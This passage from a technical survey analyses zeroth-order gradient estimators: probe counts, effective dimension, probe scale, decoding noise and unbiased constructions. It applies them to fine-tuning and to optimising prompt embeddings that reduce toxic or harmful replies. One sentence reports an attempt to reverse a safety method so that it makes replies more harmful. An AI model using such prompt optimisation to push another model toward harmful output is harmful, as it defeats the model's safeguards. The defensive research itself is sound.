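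The proof uses a linear function whose $n$ slopes are each $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, with the signs hidden from the optimiser. Each coordinate in which the optimiser ends up on the wrong side adds a penalty to the final score, so optimising well requires finding most of the signs. But each evaluation returns a single noisy number that combines all the coordinates, so it gives little information about any one of them. Finding most of the signs therefore takes a number of evaluations proportional to $n$, however the optimiser chooses its points.

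Two evaluations per random sample are far better than one, because their shared noise cancels in the difference. Duchi and colleagues show that with only one evaluation per sample, the number of iterations needed rises to at least order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. This matters for a language model that samples its words, because two of its replies share their randomness only if they use the same random seed.

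They also looked at kinks. At the tip of a cone, the expected squared length of a one-probe estimate grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$, because the score rises in every direction. They shift the base point by a random amount before probing, so that it is unlikely to sit on the kink, and then use a much smaller probe. This brings the expected squared length back to order $n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Shamir, 2017) gives a simpler algorithm that is optimal for all convex Lipschitz functions, with or without kinks.

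These are worst-case results, so a particular objective can be much easier. A method can beat them only if the objective has some special structure.

### The case against random probes

Berahas and colleagues argue that standard optimisation algorithms should use coordinate-wise differences rather than random probes if both need on the order of $n$ queries. They mean algorithms that use a line search, which tries different step lengths until the score falls by enough. The convergence theory for these algorithms requires a relative error $\theta$ below 1/2, at least with high enough probability.

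Coordinate-wise differences meet this condition with $n$ directions, provided the noise is small enough. For Gaussian probes to meet it with probability $1 - \delta$, Berahas and colleagues prove that it suffices to take about

$$N = \frac{36\,n}{\delta\,\theta^2},$$

plus a smaller term that is also proportional to $n$. With $\theta = 1/2$ and even odds of success, this is 288 probes per dimension, or about 149 million for the 126-token prompt. A more detailed version of the bound replaces the 36 with roughly 9 when $n$ is large.

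They acknowledge that the dependence on $\delta$ is probably too pessimistic, and in high dimensions it is very pessimistic. Their formulas for a linear function imply that the squared relative error stays within a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/n + 2/N}$ of its average, $(n+1)/N$. For the long prompt, that fraction is 0.2%. The probability of success therefore rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as $N$ passes $4n$, about 2.1 million probes. This is far fewer than 149 million, but still four times what the coordinate-wise method uses.

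At least order $n$ probes are necessary. Berahas and colleagues prove that, for a linear function with $n \ge 15$, using fewer than $(1 - 2\sqrt{\delta})(n+1)/\theta^2$ probes fails with probability at least $\delta$. At $\theta = 1/2$, a failure rate below 1% therefore requires at least $3.2(n+1)$ probes.

Averaging $n$ random probes gives a much worse gradient estimate than $n$ coordinate steps, even though $n$ independent slopes determine a linear function. The error comes from the averaging. If the probes are the rows of a matrix $Q$, multiplying each probe by its slope and averaging gives $\frac{1}{n}Q^{\top}Q\,\nabla\Phi$. The matrix $\frac{1}{n}Q^{\top}Q$ equals the identity on average, but any single draw is far from the identity, and making the probes smaller doesn't change that. Solving the $n$ slope equations for the gradient avoids this error and recovers the gradient of a linear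 function exactly. Choosing $n$ orthogonal probes also avoids it.

Their simulations agree with the formulas. For a linear function in 32 dimensions, they computed the estimate 10,000 times for each of ten values of $N$. With one probe, the relative error was never below 1. With 128 probes ($4n$), it was below 1/2 about half the time, and the formula above gives a root-mean-square error of 0.51.

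They then tested the estimates on 69 standard test functions, at 5,330 points along the paths that gradient descent takes on them. The table gives the percentage of points at which each estimate had a relative error below 1/2, first with exact function values and a probe scale of $10^{-5}$, then with errors of up to 0.0001 in the function values and a probe scale of $10^{-3}$.

| Directions | Forward, exact | Forward, noisy | Central, exact | Central, noisy |
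|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ coordinates | 95.1 | 59.0 | 98.8 | 80.6 |
| $n$ Gaussian probes | 6.2 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| $2n$ Gaussian probes | 14.5 | 11.1 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| $4n$ Gaussian probes | 49.7 | 32.7 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| $8n$ Gaussian probes | 84.0 | 62.6 | 87.3 | 76.7 |

Even with eight times as many probes, Gaussian probing performs worse than the coordinate method when the function values are exact, and only about as well when they are noisy.

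Berahas and colleagues found that randomness helped on some reinforcement-learning tasks where coordinate-wise differences performed poorly. They attribute this to coordinate-wise differences getting stuck in local optima that a random method can escape. But random orthogonal directions gave the same benefit and did better than Gaussian probes.

### Many cheap steps

This objection is weakest in its accuracy condition, because an optimiser that can take many steps doesn't need a relative error below 1/2 at every one. Even in the experiments of Berahas and colleagues, the best Gaussian variant of the line-search algorithm used only $n$ probes per step, a number that rarely met the condition in the table.

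The descent bound allows a direct comparison of cost. A step with $N$ forward differences uses $N + 1$ queries and is guaranteed $N/(N+n+1)$ of the progress of an exact gradient step. Its progress per query is therefore

$$\frac{N}{(N+1)(N+n+1)} ,$$

compared with $1/(n+1)$ for a coordinate-wise gradient. In 516,096 dimensions, a single probe achieves half the coordinate-wise rate and eight probes achieve 89%. The best choice is about $\sqrt{n}$, or 718 probes, which nearly matches it. Anything between 8 and 50,000 probes comes within about 12%. Extra probes sharpen each step almost exactly in proportion to what they cost, until $N$ becomes comparable with $n$.

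Duchi and colleagues find the same trade-off in their noisy setting. With $m$ evaluations per step and $k$ steps, the best achievable error is of order $\sqrt{n/(mk)}$ until $m$ reaches $n$. For a fixed total number of queries $mk$, the guarantee is therefore the same whether the optimiser takes a few accurate steps or many rough ones.

By this argument, random probes aren't wasteful, but they still need many queries. Matching one exact gradient step on the long prompt takes about 64,500 steps of nine queries each, or 581,000 queries, while the coordinate-wise method takes 516,097. The practical advantage of random probes is that they allow a first step after nine queries and can stop whenever the score is low enough. The argument doesn't help someone who can make only a few dozen queries.

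### Effective dimension

Often, $n$ is the wrong measure of how many probes are needed. The descent bound allows for curvature as large as $L$ in every direction. If the objective instead curves in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, sideways motion does little harm, and the optimiser can take much longer steps.

Replace the bound $L\|g\|^2$ with the actual curvature along the step, $g^{\top}Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a bowl-shaped objective and a single Gaussian probe,

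$$\mathbb{E}\left[g^{\top}Hg\right] = \|\nabla\Phi\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + 2\,\nabla\Phi^{\top}H\,\nabla\Phi \;\le\; (r + 2)\,L\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2, \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{L},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions and $L$ is the largest of them. The number $r$ is the effective rank. If every direction curves equally, $r = n$ and nothing changes. If 200 directions curve equally and the others are flat, $r = 200$, and the slowdown falls from $n + 2$ to 202. With eight probes, it would take about 26 steps to match an exact gradient step, instead of 64,500.

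The angle doesn't improve. The estimate is still 89.8 degrees from the gradient, and all that changes is the price of the sideways movement.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used this argument to explain a result that classical theory seemed to rule out. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a particular task. It normally relies on backpropagation, which in their tests took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. Their method, MeZO, estimates the gradient with respect to the model's weights from one central difference per step. It regenerates the probe from a random seed instead of storing it, so it needs no more memory than running the model.

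On OPT-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, the best of three MeZO variants beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1 percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks. It was clearly worse on the other four, by 14 points in the worst case. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 625, so MeZO took 32 times as many. If the slowdown were proportional to the number of weights, it would have taken 13 billion times as many. The comparison is rough because the ordinary runs used Adam, a more sophisticated optimiser, but no such detail could explain the gap between 32 and 13 billion.

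The outcome of a run depends only on the random seed and one measured slope per step. Malladi and colleagues calculate that a record of a 20,000-step run on a model with 66 billion weights takes up less than 0.1 megabytes. All the useful change to those weights is a combination of 20,000 random directions.

They start with probes of fixed length, for which the expected squared length of the estimate is $(n + N - 1)/N$ times that of the gradient, nearly the same unfavourable factor as for Gaussian probes. They then assume that the loss has a small effective rank $r$ near the current weights, and prove that the slowdown is proportional to $r/N$ and independent of $n$. Under stronger assumptions, the same holds for the whole run up to convergence.

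Malladi and colleagues did not measure $r$, because doing so for a large language model would take too much computation, so the support is indirect. Earlier studies had found that the curvature of trained networks is close to zero in all but a few directions, and that fine-tuning can succeed while adjusting fewer than 200 parameters. Malladi and colleagues also compared tuning all the weights with tuning only small add-on modules, which cuts $n$ by orders of magnitude. If $n$ governed the speed, the small modules should have trained far faster, but all the variants converged at similar rates.

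Previous training seems essential. MeZO worked only when the wording of the task resembled the pretraining text, and the theory assumes a model that has already made substantial progress toward solving the task.

### Fine-tuning after MeZO

Later work mostly accepts that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension and tries to exploit this by confining the probes to a small subspace. This goes further than MeZO's argument because, if the subspace contains most of the gradient, the smaller dimension also replaces $n$ in the cosine, so the estimate aligns better with the gradient.

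*Towards Fast LLM Fine-Tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (Mi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of the gradient estimate grows linearly with the number of weights the probes perturb. Its method periodically uses some probes to roughly estimate the gradient, extracts the main directions of that estimate, and draws the following probes only from those directions. Compared with earlier zeroth-order methods, including MeZO, it cut the number of training iterations by up to about 81% and raised accuracy by up to 6% on classification tasks.

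*RoZO* (Song and Li, 2026) takes the subspace from the structure of the add-on modules instead. A module of rank $r$ attached to a weight matrix with $p$ rows and $q$ columns has on the order of $r(p+q)$ adjustable numbers, and RoZO's convergence rate depends on this count, not on the size of the matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, that is about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On OPT-13B, RoZO beat plain MeZO on all 11 tasks, by 1.1 to 4.4 points.

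These gains are small compared with the 256-fold reduction in dimension, as would be expected if the effective dimension was already small, since removing flat directions would then help little. But Song and Li also changed the momentum and the step-size control, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Their method still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same four tasks where MeZO had, with a largest gap of 14 points.

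In a more extreme example, Dailey and colleagues used evolution strategies with 30 probes to train a model with 7 billion weights on Sudoku. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.00007, yet the model improved. Training from scratch needs far more probes, which fits the view of Malladi and colleagues that pretraining makes a loss easy for such methods.

It is less clear whether a small effective rank can be assumed for prompts. The evidence for it comes from losses like the one that pretraining lowered by adjusting the language model's weights. The harmfulness of a reply as a function of the prompt's embeddings is a different function, and no training has lowered it for the prompt in question. Saglam and Kalogerias, whose eight-probe steps often succeed on prompts, note that the variance grows with the embedding dimension, but their guarantees assume only smoothness. Even with an effective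 rank of 200, each of their steps would be guaranteed only about 1/26 of the progress of an exact gradient step.

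## How large the probes should be

The probe scale $\mu$ has no effect on the estimate when the objective is linear and the scores are exact. Real objectives curve, which makes the measured slope wrong when the probes are large. Real scores also contain errors, and the estimator divides these by $\mu$, so they distort the slope more when the probes are small.

### The error from curvature

Suppose that the gradient of $\Phi$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The score at $x + \mu u$ then differs from the straight-line prediction by at most $L\mu^2\|u\|^2/2$. The estimator divides this error by $\mu$ and multiplies it by $u$, so a probe contributes an error of length at most $(\mu L/2)\|u\|^3$. By averaging this over all probes, Nesterov bounds the bias:

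$$\|\nabla\Phi_\mu(x) - \nabla\Phi(x)\| \le \frac{\mu}{2}\,L\,(n+3)^{3/2}.$$

This bound is very loose in high dimensions because it adds the lengths of errors that point in different directions and mostly cancel. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so $\nabla\Phi_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\Phi(x+\mu u)]$. Each gradient in that average differs from $\nabla\Phi(x)$ by at most $L\mu\|u\|$, and the mean of $\|u\|$ is at most $\sqrt n$. The bias is therefore at most $\mu L\sqrt n$, which is the bound Berahas and colleagues use. For the 126-token prompt, with $n = 516{,}096$, this bound is about 258,000 times smaller than Nesterov's.

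The bias falls faster as $\mu$ shrinks if the second derivatives also change gradually, by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Nesterov's bound becomes $(\mu^2/6)\,M\,(n+4)^2$, and Berahas and colleagues' becomes $nM\mu^2$. The probes $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, so the effects of constant curvature cancel and only changes in curvature remain.

Forward and central differences have the same expected value, so both get this improvement to order $\mu^2$. Central differences also reduce the scatter. In a forward difference, curvature adds $(\mu/2)\,u^{\top}Hu$ to the slope along each probe, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If many directions curve, this term is nearly the same for every probe. The estimate multiplies it by the random probe, so its contribution averages to zero over many probes, but with eight probes it can outweigh the gradient. A central difference cancels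 the term within each pair of queries. In Nesterov's bound on the mean squared length of the estimate, switching to central differences cuts the curvature term to a quarter, and to order $\mu^4$ when the second derivatives change gradually.

### The error from noise

If each score can be off by $\varepsilon$, the difference between two scores can be off by $2\varepsilon$ and the slope by $2\varepsilon/\mu$, so halving $\mu$ doubles the possible error in the slope.

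Whether it matters depends on how much the score really changes. Along a Gaussian probe, the true change is about $\mu\,\nabla\Phi^{\top}u$, whose typical size is $\mu\|\nabla\Phi\|$ in any number of dimensions. Now let the errors be random and independent, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The difference then has an error of typical size $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Comparing the two squared sizes gives a noise ratio

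$$s = \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\mu^2\|\nabla\Phi\|^2},$$

and the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient becomes

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{N + 1 + n(1+s)}} .$$

With eight probes on the 126-token prompt, the cosine is 0.0039 with exact scores and 0.0028 when the noise is as large as the true change ($s = 1$). It drops to 0.0004 when the noise is ten times the true change ($s = 100$). At that noise level, the estimate points uphill only about 61% of the time, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance.

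### The compromise

Berahas and colleagues assume only that no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The errors may be random or systematic. For forward differences with Gaussian probes, their bound on the combined bias from curvature and noise is

$$\sqrt n\left(L\mu + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right).$$

The first term grows with $\mu$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative $L - \varepsilon/\mu^2$ to zero gives $\mu = \sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$. At that point the two terms are equal, and the bound is $2\sqrt{nL\varepsilon}$. The same calculation gives the best radius for the other estimators:

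| Directions | Difference | Bound on the error | Best $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Forward | $\sqrt n\,(L\mu/2 + 2\varepsilon/\mu)$ | $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$ |
| Coordinates | Central | $\sqrt n\,(M\mu^2/6 + \varepsilon/\mu)$ | $\sqrt[3]{3\varepsilon/M}$ |
| Gaussian | Forward | $\sqrt n\,(L\mu + \varepsilon/\mu)$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$ |
| Gaussian | Central | $nM\mu^2 + \sqrt n\,\varepsilon/\mu$ | $\sqrt[3]{\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n\,M)}$ |

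The Gaussian rows leave out the scatter from using a finite number of probes, which comes on top. (The summary at the front of the paper lists both central radii about 26% larger than the derivations give, which makes little practical difference.)

The forward bound is at least $2\sqrt{nL\varepsilon}$ for any choice of $\mu$. Berahas and colleagues warn that once the true gradient is smaller than roughly this, the estimates may no longer be accurate enough for the optimiser to make progress. They add that one has to know or estimate $\varepsilon$ and $L$, and that overestimating them makes the optimiser stall earlier. For a closed scorer, one can estimate the size of random noise by repeating queries, but usually has to guess $L$.

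For example, a scorer that rounds to two decimals has $\varepsilon = 0.005$. If the exact score along one coordinate is $0.304 + 0.2z + 0.25z^2$, the true slope at $z = 0$ is 0.2 and the second derivative is 0.5 everywhere, so $L = 0.5$. The best forward radius is then $2\sqrt{0.005/0.5} = 0.2$.

| $\mu$ | Rounded scores at $0$ and $\mu$ | Forward slope | Bound on the forward error | Central slope |
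|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.30, 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

At $\mu = 0.001$, rounding hides the change. At 0.01, the score happens to cross a rounding boundary, and the forward slope is five times too steep. At 1, rounding hardly matters, but curvature more than doubles the forward slope. The central difference is correct at both larger radii because the curvature here is constant and cancels. A real score between 0 and 1 has to level off somewhere, so central differences also eventually fail as $\mu$ grows.

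### Where the noise comes from

In a language model followed by a scorer, the largest source of noise is usually random decoding. The model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. Saglam and Kalogerias ran most of their experiments at 0.1, where they regard the scores as approximately deterministic.

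At higher temperatures, the noise in the scores can be much larger than the change a probe causes. Safety-trained models tend to either refuse a request or comply, as Saglam and Kalogerias note, so the scores of their replies can jump between two levels. Suppose a prompt's replies score 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half. A single score then has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.64. If a probe changes the expected score by 0.02, the noise in the difference is 32 times as large as the change.

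Such noise has a mean of zero around the expected score, so it averages out. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, analyse errors of this kind and reach the opposite conclusion to the one Berahas and colleagues reached for bounded, possibly systematic errors. With averaged Gaussian directions, the number of observations that guarantees a nearly flat point grows as $n^2$. With coordinate directions, it grows as $n^{2.5}$ if the second derivatives change gradually, and as $n^3$ if only the gradient does. These results weaken the case against random probes for a model that samples its replies, though they are upper bounds and so don't prove that coordinate directions do worse.

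If a deterministic model's scorer rounds its output, repeating a query doesn't reduce the rounding error, because the same input always gives the same error. Larger probes help because they produce score changes that span several rounding steps.

Numerical precision sets another lower limit on $\mu$. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so adding a perturbation smaller than half that gap leaves the number unchanged. The order in which a processor adds up a long list of numbers can also change the last digits of the sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model outputs, and therefore the rest of the reply.

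Finally, a small probe may leave the score exactly the same because it does not change the text. At a temperature near zero, it can shift all the token probabilities without changing which token is most likely at each step, so the scorer receives an identical reply. If none of the eight probes changes the reply, the estimate is zero. The normalised update then divides zero by zero, and the pseudocode that Saglam and Kalogerias published for their safety method has no rule for this case. If just one probe changes the reply, the estimate is a multiple of that probe. The normalised step then follows the probe if the score fell, or goes in the opposite direction if the score rose. This is closer to trying one random change and keeping or reversing it than to averaging slopes.

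Scores can also flatten out near zero. Saglam and Kalogerias tried reversing their method to make replies more harmful, and they suggest that this failed partly because the starting scores were already so low that score differences were mostly noise. They met a similar problem in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026), where the score measures the model's confidence in a prompt's worked examples. This score is built from exponentials of average log-probabilities, so its slope with respect to those averages shrinks in proportion to the score. They skip the optimisation when the starting score is below 0.05.

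### Averaging several completions

The obvious remedy for random decoding is to generate several replies to the same input and average their scores. The average estimates the expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(f(X))\right] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid X)\,h(y),$$

where the sum runs over all possible replies $y$, and $p(y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given the embeddings $X$. Only the probabilities depend on $X$, and they change smoothly, so the expected score does too, even if the scorer jumps from one text to the next. It would be smooth even for a scorer that returned only a true/false flag, since the average would then estimate the probability of a flagged reply.

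Averaging $m$ completions still gives a noisy estimate of this smooth function, but it reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt m$. In the example with scores of 0 and 0.9, eight completions reduce it from 0.45 to 0.16, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,000.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested the remedy in their detoxification work, at a temperature of 1.0. They used 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations and two models, GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and Qwen3-4B (4 billion). Each evaluation averaged eight completions and each step used eight probes, so a step took $(8+1)\times 8 = 72$ runs of the model instead of 9. After optimisation, neither model produced a continuation that was toxic by their measure in 25 samples per prompt.

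It also needed fewer steps than at a temperature of 0.1, but many more runs in total:

| Model | Steps at 0.1 | Runs at 0.1 | Steps at 1.0 | Runs at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 3.17 | about 29 | 2.22 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.63 | about 15 | 1.35 | about 97 |

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the drop in steps to the lower variance of the estimate, and add that fewer than eight completions might be enough. But the comparison changes both the temperature and the number of completions, so it can't separate their effects. Temperature also affects how toxic the replies are initially, and so how far the score has to fall.

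For a fixed number of perturbed runs, adding new probes improves the gradient estimate more than averaging repeated completions for each probe. With $N$ probes and $m$ completions per evaluation, the relative squared error is about $(n/N)(1 + s/m)$. For $B = N \times m$ perturbed runs, this equals $n(m+s)/B$, which is smallest at $m = 1$. With $s = 1$ and 64 perturbed runs, 64 probes with one completion each give a squared error 4.5 times smaller than eight probes with eight completions each. If the noise is very large, the two errors are about equal. Averaging is also useful for measuring the current prompt reliably enough to decide when to stop.

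### Sweeps of the probe scale

Saglam and Kalogerias varied $\mu$ in all three of their 2026 papers, keeping the other settings at their tuned values.

| Task | Model | Tuned $\mu$ | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification | GPT-2 Large | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Detoxification | Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Safety | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.15 |
| Safety | Gemma 3 1B | 0.075 | 0.005 to 0.15 |
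| In-context learning | Qwen3-4B | 0.004 | several around 0.004 |

Results did not steadily improve or worsen as $\mu$ grew in any of the sweeps. On the safety task, Llama's results hardly changed across a 30-fold range of $\mu$, while Gemma's varied more.

The explanations for this differ between papers. According to the detoxification paper, each $\mu$ defines a different smoothed objective, so descent can end in different local minima, and their toxicity need not rise or fall steadily with $\mu$. The explanation in the other two papers is the trade-off between bias and variance. For Llama's insensitivity, Saglam and Kalogerias propose that harmful prompts usually sit close to a broad region of safe behaviour, so even a crude direction leads there.

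A trade-off between bias and variance should make results poor at both ends of the range and best in the middle, which is more specific than a lack of steady change. Across Llama's range, the noise error in each slope should shrink 30-fold from the smallest $\mu$ to the largest, while the bound on the curvature bias grows 30-fold. Nearly constant results suggest that neither error mattered much. The estimate could have been good enough throughout, or the outcome could have depended little on the direction of the step. The sweeps don't show which, because normalisation gives every step the same length whatever the quality of the estimate.

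One comparison does agree with the theory. The in-context learning score comes from log-probabilities that the model computes in a single pass, without generating text, so it has no decoding noise. With less noise, the best $\mu$ should be smaller. For Qwen3-4B it was 0.004, compared with 0.01 for detoxification. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support.

### Probe size and step size

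A probe perturbs every coordinate at once, so it can move the input far even when $\mu$ is a small value such as 0.1. A standard Gaussian vector in $n$ dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt n$, so a probe moves the input by about $\mu\sqrt n$. Hikima and Takeda find that Gaussian directions therefore need a $\mu$ that is $1/\sqrt n$ times the value used for directions of length 1.

In the safety experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, $\mu$ was 0.1 and each token had 4,096 coordinates, so a probe moved each token by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$. The step that followed had a length of 1.3 over the whole prompt. In a prompt of 126 tokens, the step was spread almost evenly, so it moved each token by about $1.3/\sqrt{126} = 0.116$. The probe therefore moved each token about 55 times as far as the step did.

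The other models in these experiments show the same pattern to varying degrees. The table uses a prompt length of 126 tokens throughout, although each model tokenizes text slightly differently.

| Model | $\mu$ | Probe length per token | Step length per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.22 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.12 | 55 |
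| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.075 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 16 |

The Llama sweep didn't test any probes as short as the step. Its smallest $\mu$, 0.005, gives a probe length of 0.32 per token, nearly three times the step length.

These lengths are best compared with the length of an ordinary token embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias used the average embedding length to set the range of $\mu$ for each model in their detoxification work, but they don't report the values. Their cosine threshold of 0.2 gives a rough reference point, though it applies to the updated embeddings and not to the probes. If Llama's embeddings are typically shorter than about 1.3, the perturbed prompts lie outside the region the method allows for the final prompt.

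Weak evidence suggests that Llama still gives meaningful replies at such distances. RESTA, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, worked better on Llama at a noise scale of 0.08 than at its original setting of 0.05. A scale of 0.08 corresponds to a noise length of 5.1 per token.

Probes of this size put all the perturbed prompts in a thin shell around the original, at a distance of about 72 for the whole 126-token prompt. The estimator compares scores on different sides of this shell, so it does not measure the slope at the original prompt. The step has length 1.3 and stays near the centre, where no probe has sampled the score. It reliably lowers the score only if the trend across the shell also holds there.

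Another problem with the forward difference here is that it compares probes on the shell with the current prompt at the centre. Suppose the current prompt scores 0.8 and all eight perturbed prompts score 0.1, perhaps because the noise has blurred the harmful request. Every slope is then $(0.1 - 0.8)/0.1 = -7$, and the method steps towards the average of the eight probes, which is a random direction. Subtracting the probes' average score instead of the current prompt's score, as Dailey and colleagues do, would give an estimate of zero.

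## Getting more from each query

Choosing a better baseline improves an estimate without using any more queries. Researchers have tried many other ways to lower the error with a fixed number of queries, such as changing the distribution of the probes, changing the formula that combines the scores, or using outside information about the gradient. *Position* (2026), a paper on zeroth-order methods in deep learning, warns that variance figures are misleading unless they come with a query count. Several published gains look smaller once one counts the queries.

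### The shape of the probes

The derivation for a linear score only requires probe entries to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with one another, so the probes need not be Gaussian. Random-sign probes, in which each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, meet this condition. Sphere probes, which are Gaussian probes rescaled to a length of exactly $\sqrt n$, also meet it.

If the entries are independent, their distribution affects the error only through $m_4$, the average fourth power of an entry. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, give the relative squared error as

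$$\frac{n + m_4 - 2}{N}.$$

Since $m_4$ is 3 for Gaussian entries and 1 for random signs, switching to signs reduces the factor $n+1$ in the squared error to $n-1$. Sphere probes also give $n-1$. Either change cuts the squared error by 12% in 16 dimensions and by 0.0004% in 516,096 dimensions. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) also finds that the advantage of random signs vanishes as the dimension grows.

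Orthogonal probes can help more. Independent probes overlap slightly, so they partly measure the same slope twice. Making them orthogonal removes the overlap and raises the typical cosine from $\sqrt{N/(N+n+1)}$ to $\sqrt{N/n}$:

| Number of probes | Cosine, independent | Cosine, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of $n$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% of $n$ | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 50% of $n$ | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 100% of $n$ | 0.71 | 1.00 |

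With only eight probes in half a million dimensions, the two cosines are practically equal.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, looked for the probe distribution with the lowest possible variance. The squared length of a one-probe estimate is $(\nabla\Phi^{\top}u)^2\,\|u\|^2$. This averages $n\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ if every probe has length $\sqrt n$, or if the length varies but the squared slope, $(\nabla\Phi^{\top}u)^2$, equals $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ for every probe. With Gaussian probes both factors vary, and longer probes tend to have steeper slopes, which raises the average to $(n+2)\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$.

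Probes with a constant squared slope are new, and Ma and Huang call them directionally aligned perturbations. To draw one, they take an ordinary random probe and reset its component along the gradient to +1 or −1, chosen at random. This makes the estimate exact along the gradient. But a Gaussian probe has a relative squared error of $n+1$, with 2 along the gradient and $n-1$ perpendicular to it, and alignment removes only the 2.

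Ma and Huang present $n\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ as the minimum for any distribution with uncorrelated entries of variance 1. That holds for probes chosen without knowledge of the gradient, averaged over its possible directions. Probes chosen with that knowledge can do far better. If 90% of them point along the gradient and 10% point in random perpendicular directions, with lengths adjusted so that every entry still has variance 1, the relative squared error of one probe is 0.11 in any number of dimensions. So the best use of a known gradient direction is to measure the slope along it.

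Because the gradient is unknown in practice, Ma and Huang spend half of the probes on an ordinary estimate, align the other half to that estimate, and average the two results. On a 16-dimensional quadratic function, this beat ordinary probes once the total exceeded 32 probes. Coordinate-wise differences would have given a nearly exact gradient there with 17 queries. On another test function, whose gradient had a single nonzero entry, they measured only the error in that entry, which is exactly the error that alignment removes.

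Ma and Huang also fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and report lower training loss than with Gaussian or sphere probes. Each step used two probes, so the guess came from one random probe, and aligning the second probe to it changes a vector of length 36,000 by about 1. The theory gives no reason to expect such a small change to help. They expect the method to suit sparse gradients, and warn that errors in the guess could outweigh the benefit when the gradient is dense.

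### Removing the bias

A finite probe scale biases the estimate, and shrinking $\mu$ reduces the bias without eliminating it. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show how to remove it completely using function values alone. Write the forward slope at scale $\mu$ as

$$D(\mu) = \frac{\Phi(x+\mu u)-\Phi(x)}{\mu},$$

and take a sequence of scales $\mu_1 > \mu_2 > \dots$ that shrinks to zero. The true slope is the limit of $D(\mu_k)$, which one can write as the first value plus all later corrections:

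$$\nabla\Phi^{\top}u = D(\mu_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left[D(\mu_{k+1}) - D(\mu_k)\right].$$

Nobody can compute infinitely many corrections, but one can pick a single $k$ at random, with probability $p_k$, and divide its correction by $p_k$:

$$D(\mu_1) + \frac{1}{p_k}\left[D(\mu_{k+1}) - D(\mu_k)\right].$$

The division compensates for the corrections left out, so the average is exactly the true slope. The proof assumes that the gradient of $\Phi$ is Lipschitz and the scales have a finite sum. Ma and Huang find that the variance bound is lowest when $p_k = (\mu_k - \mu_{k+1})/\mu_1$. For example, if each scale is half the previous one, then $p_k = 1/2^k$.

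For the earlier example $f(x,y) = x^2 + 3y$ and the probe $(0.5, -1.2)$, the forward slope at $\mu_1 = 0.1$ was −2.575 instead of −2.6. If $k = 1$, the second scale is 0.05 and its slope is −2.5875. The correction is −0.0125, and dividing it by $p_1 = 1/2$ gives −0.025. Adding this to the first slope gives exactly −2.6. Any other $k$ gives the same answer because the curvature is constant. A central difference also gives −2.6 with two queries, so the construction improves on it only where the curvature changes.

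The full formula takes up to four queries per probe. For small $\mu$, its relative squared error is about $n-1$. Four queries are also enough for a forward difference with three sphere probes, whose relative squared error is $(n-1)/3$. The full formula is unbiased, but it triples the squared error to remove a bias that is usually much smaller.

Ma and Huang propose cheaper versions that keep only some of the terms, chosen at random, but these have problems of their own:

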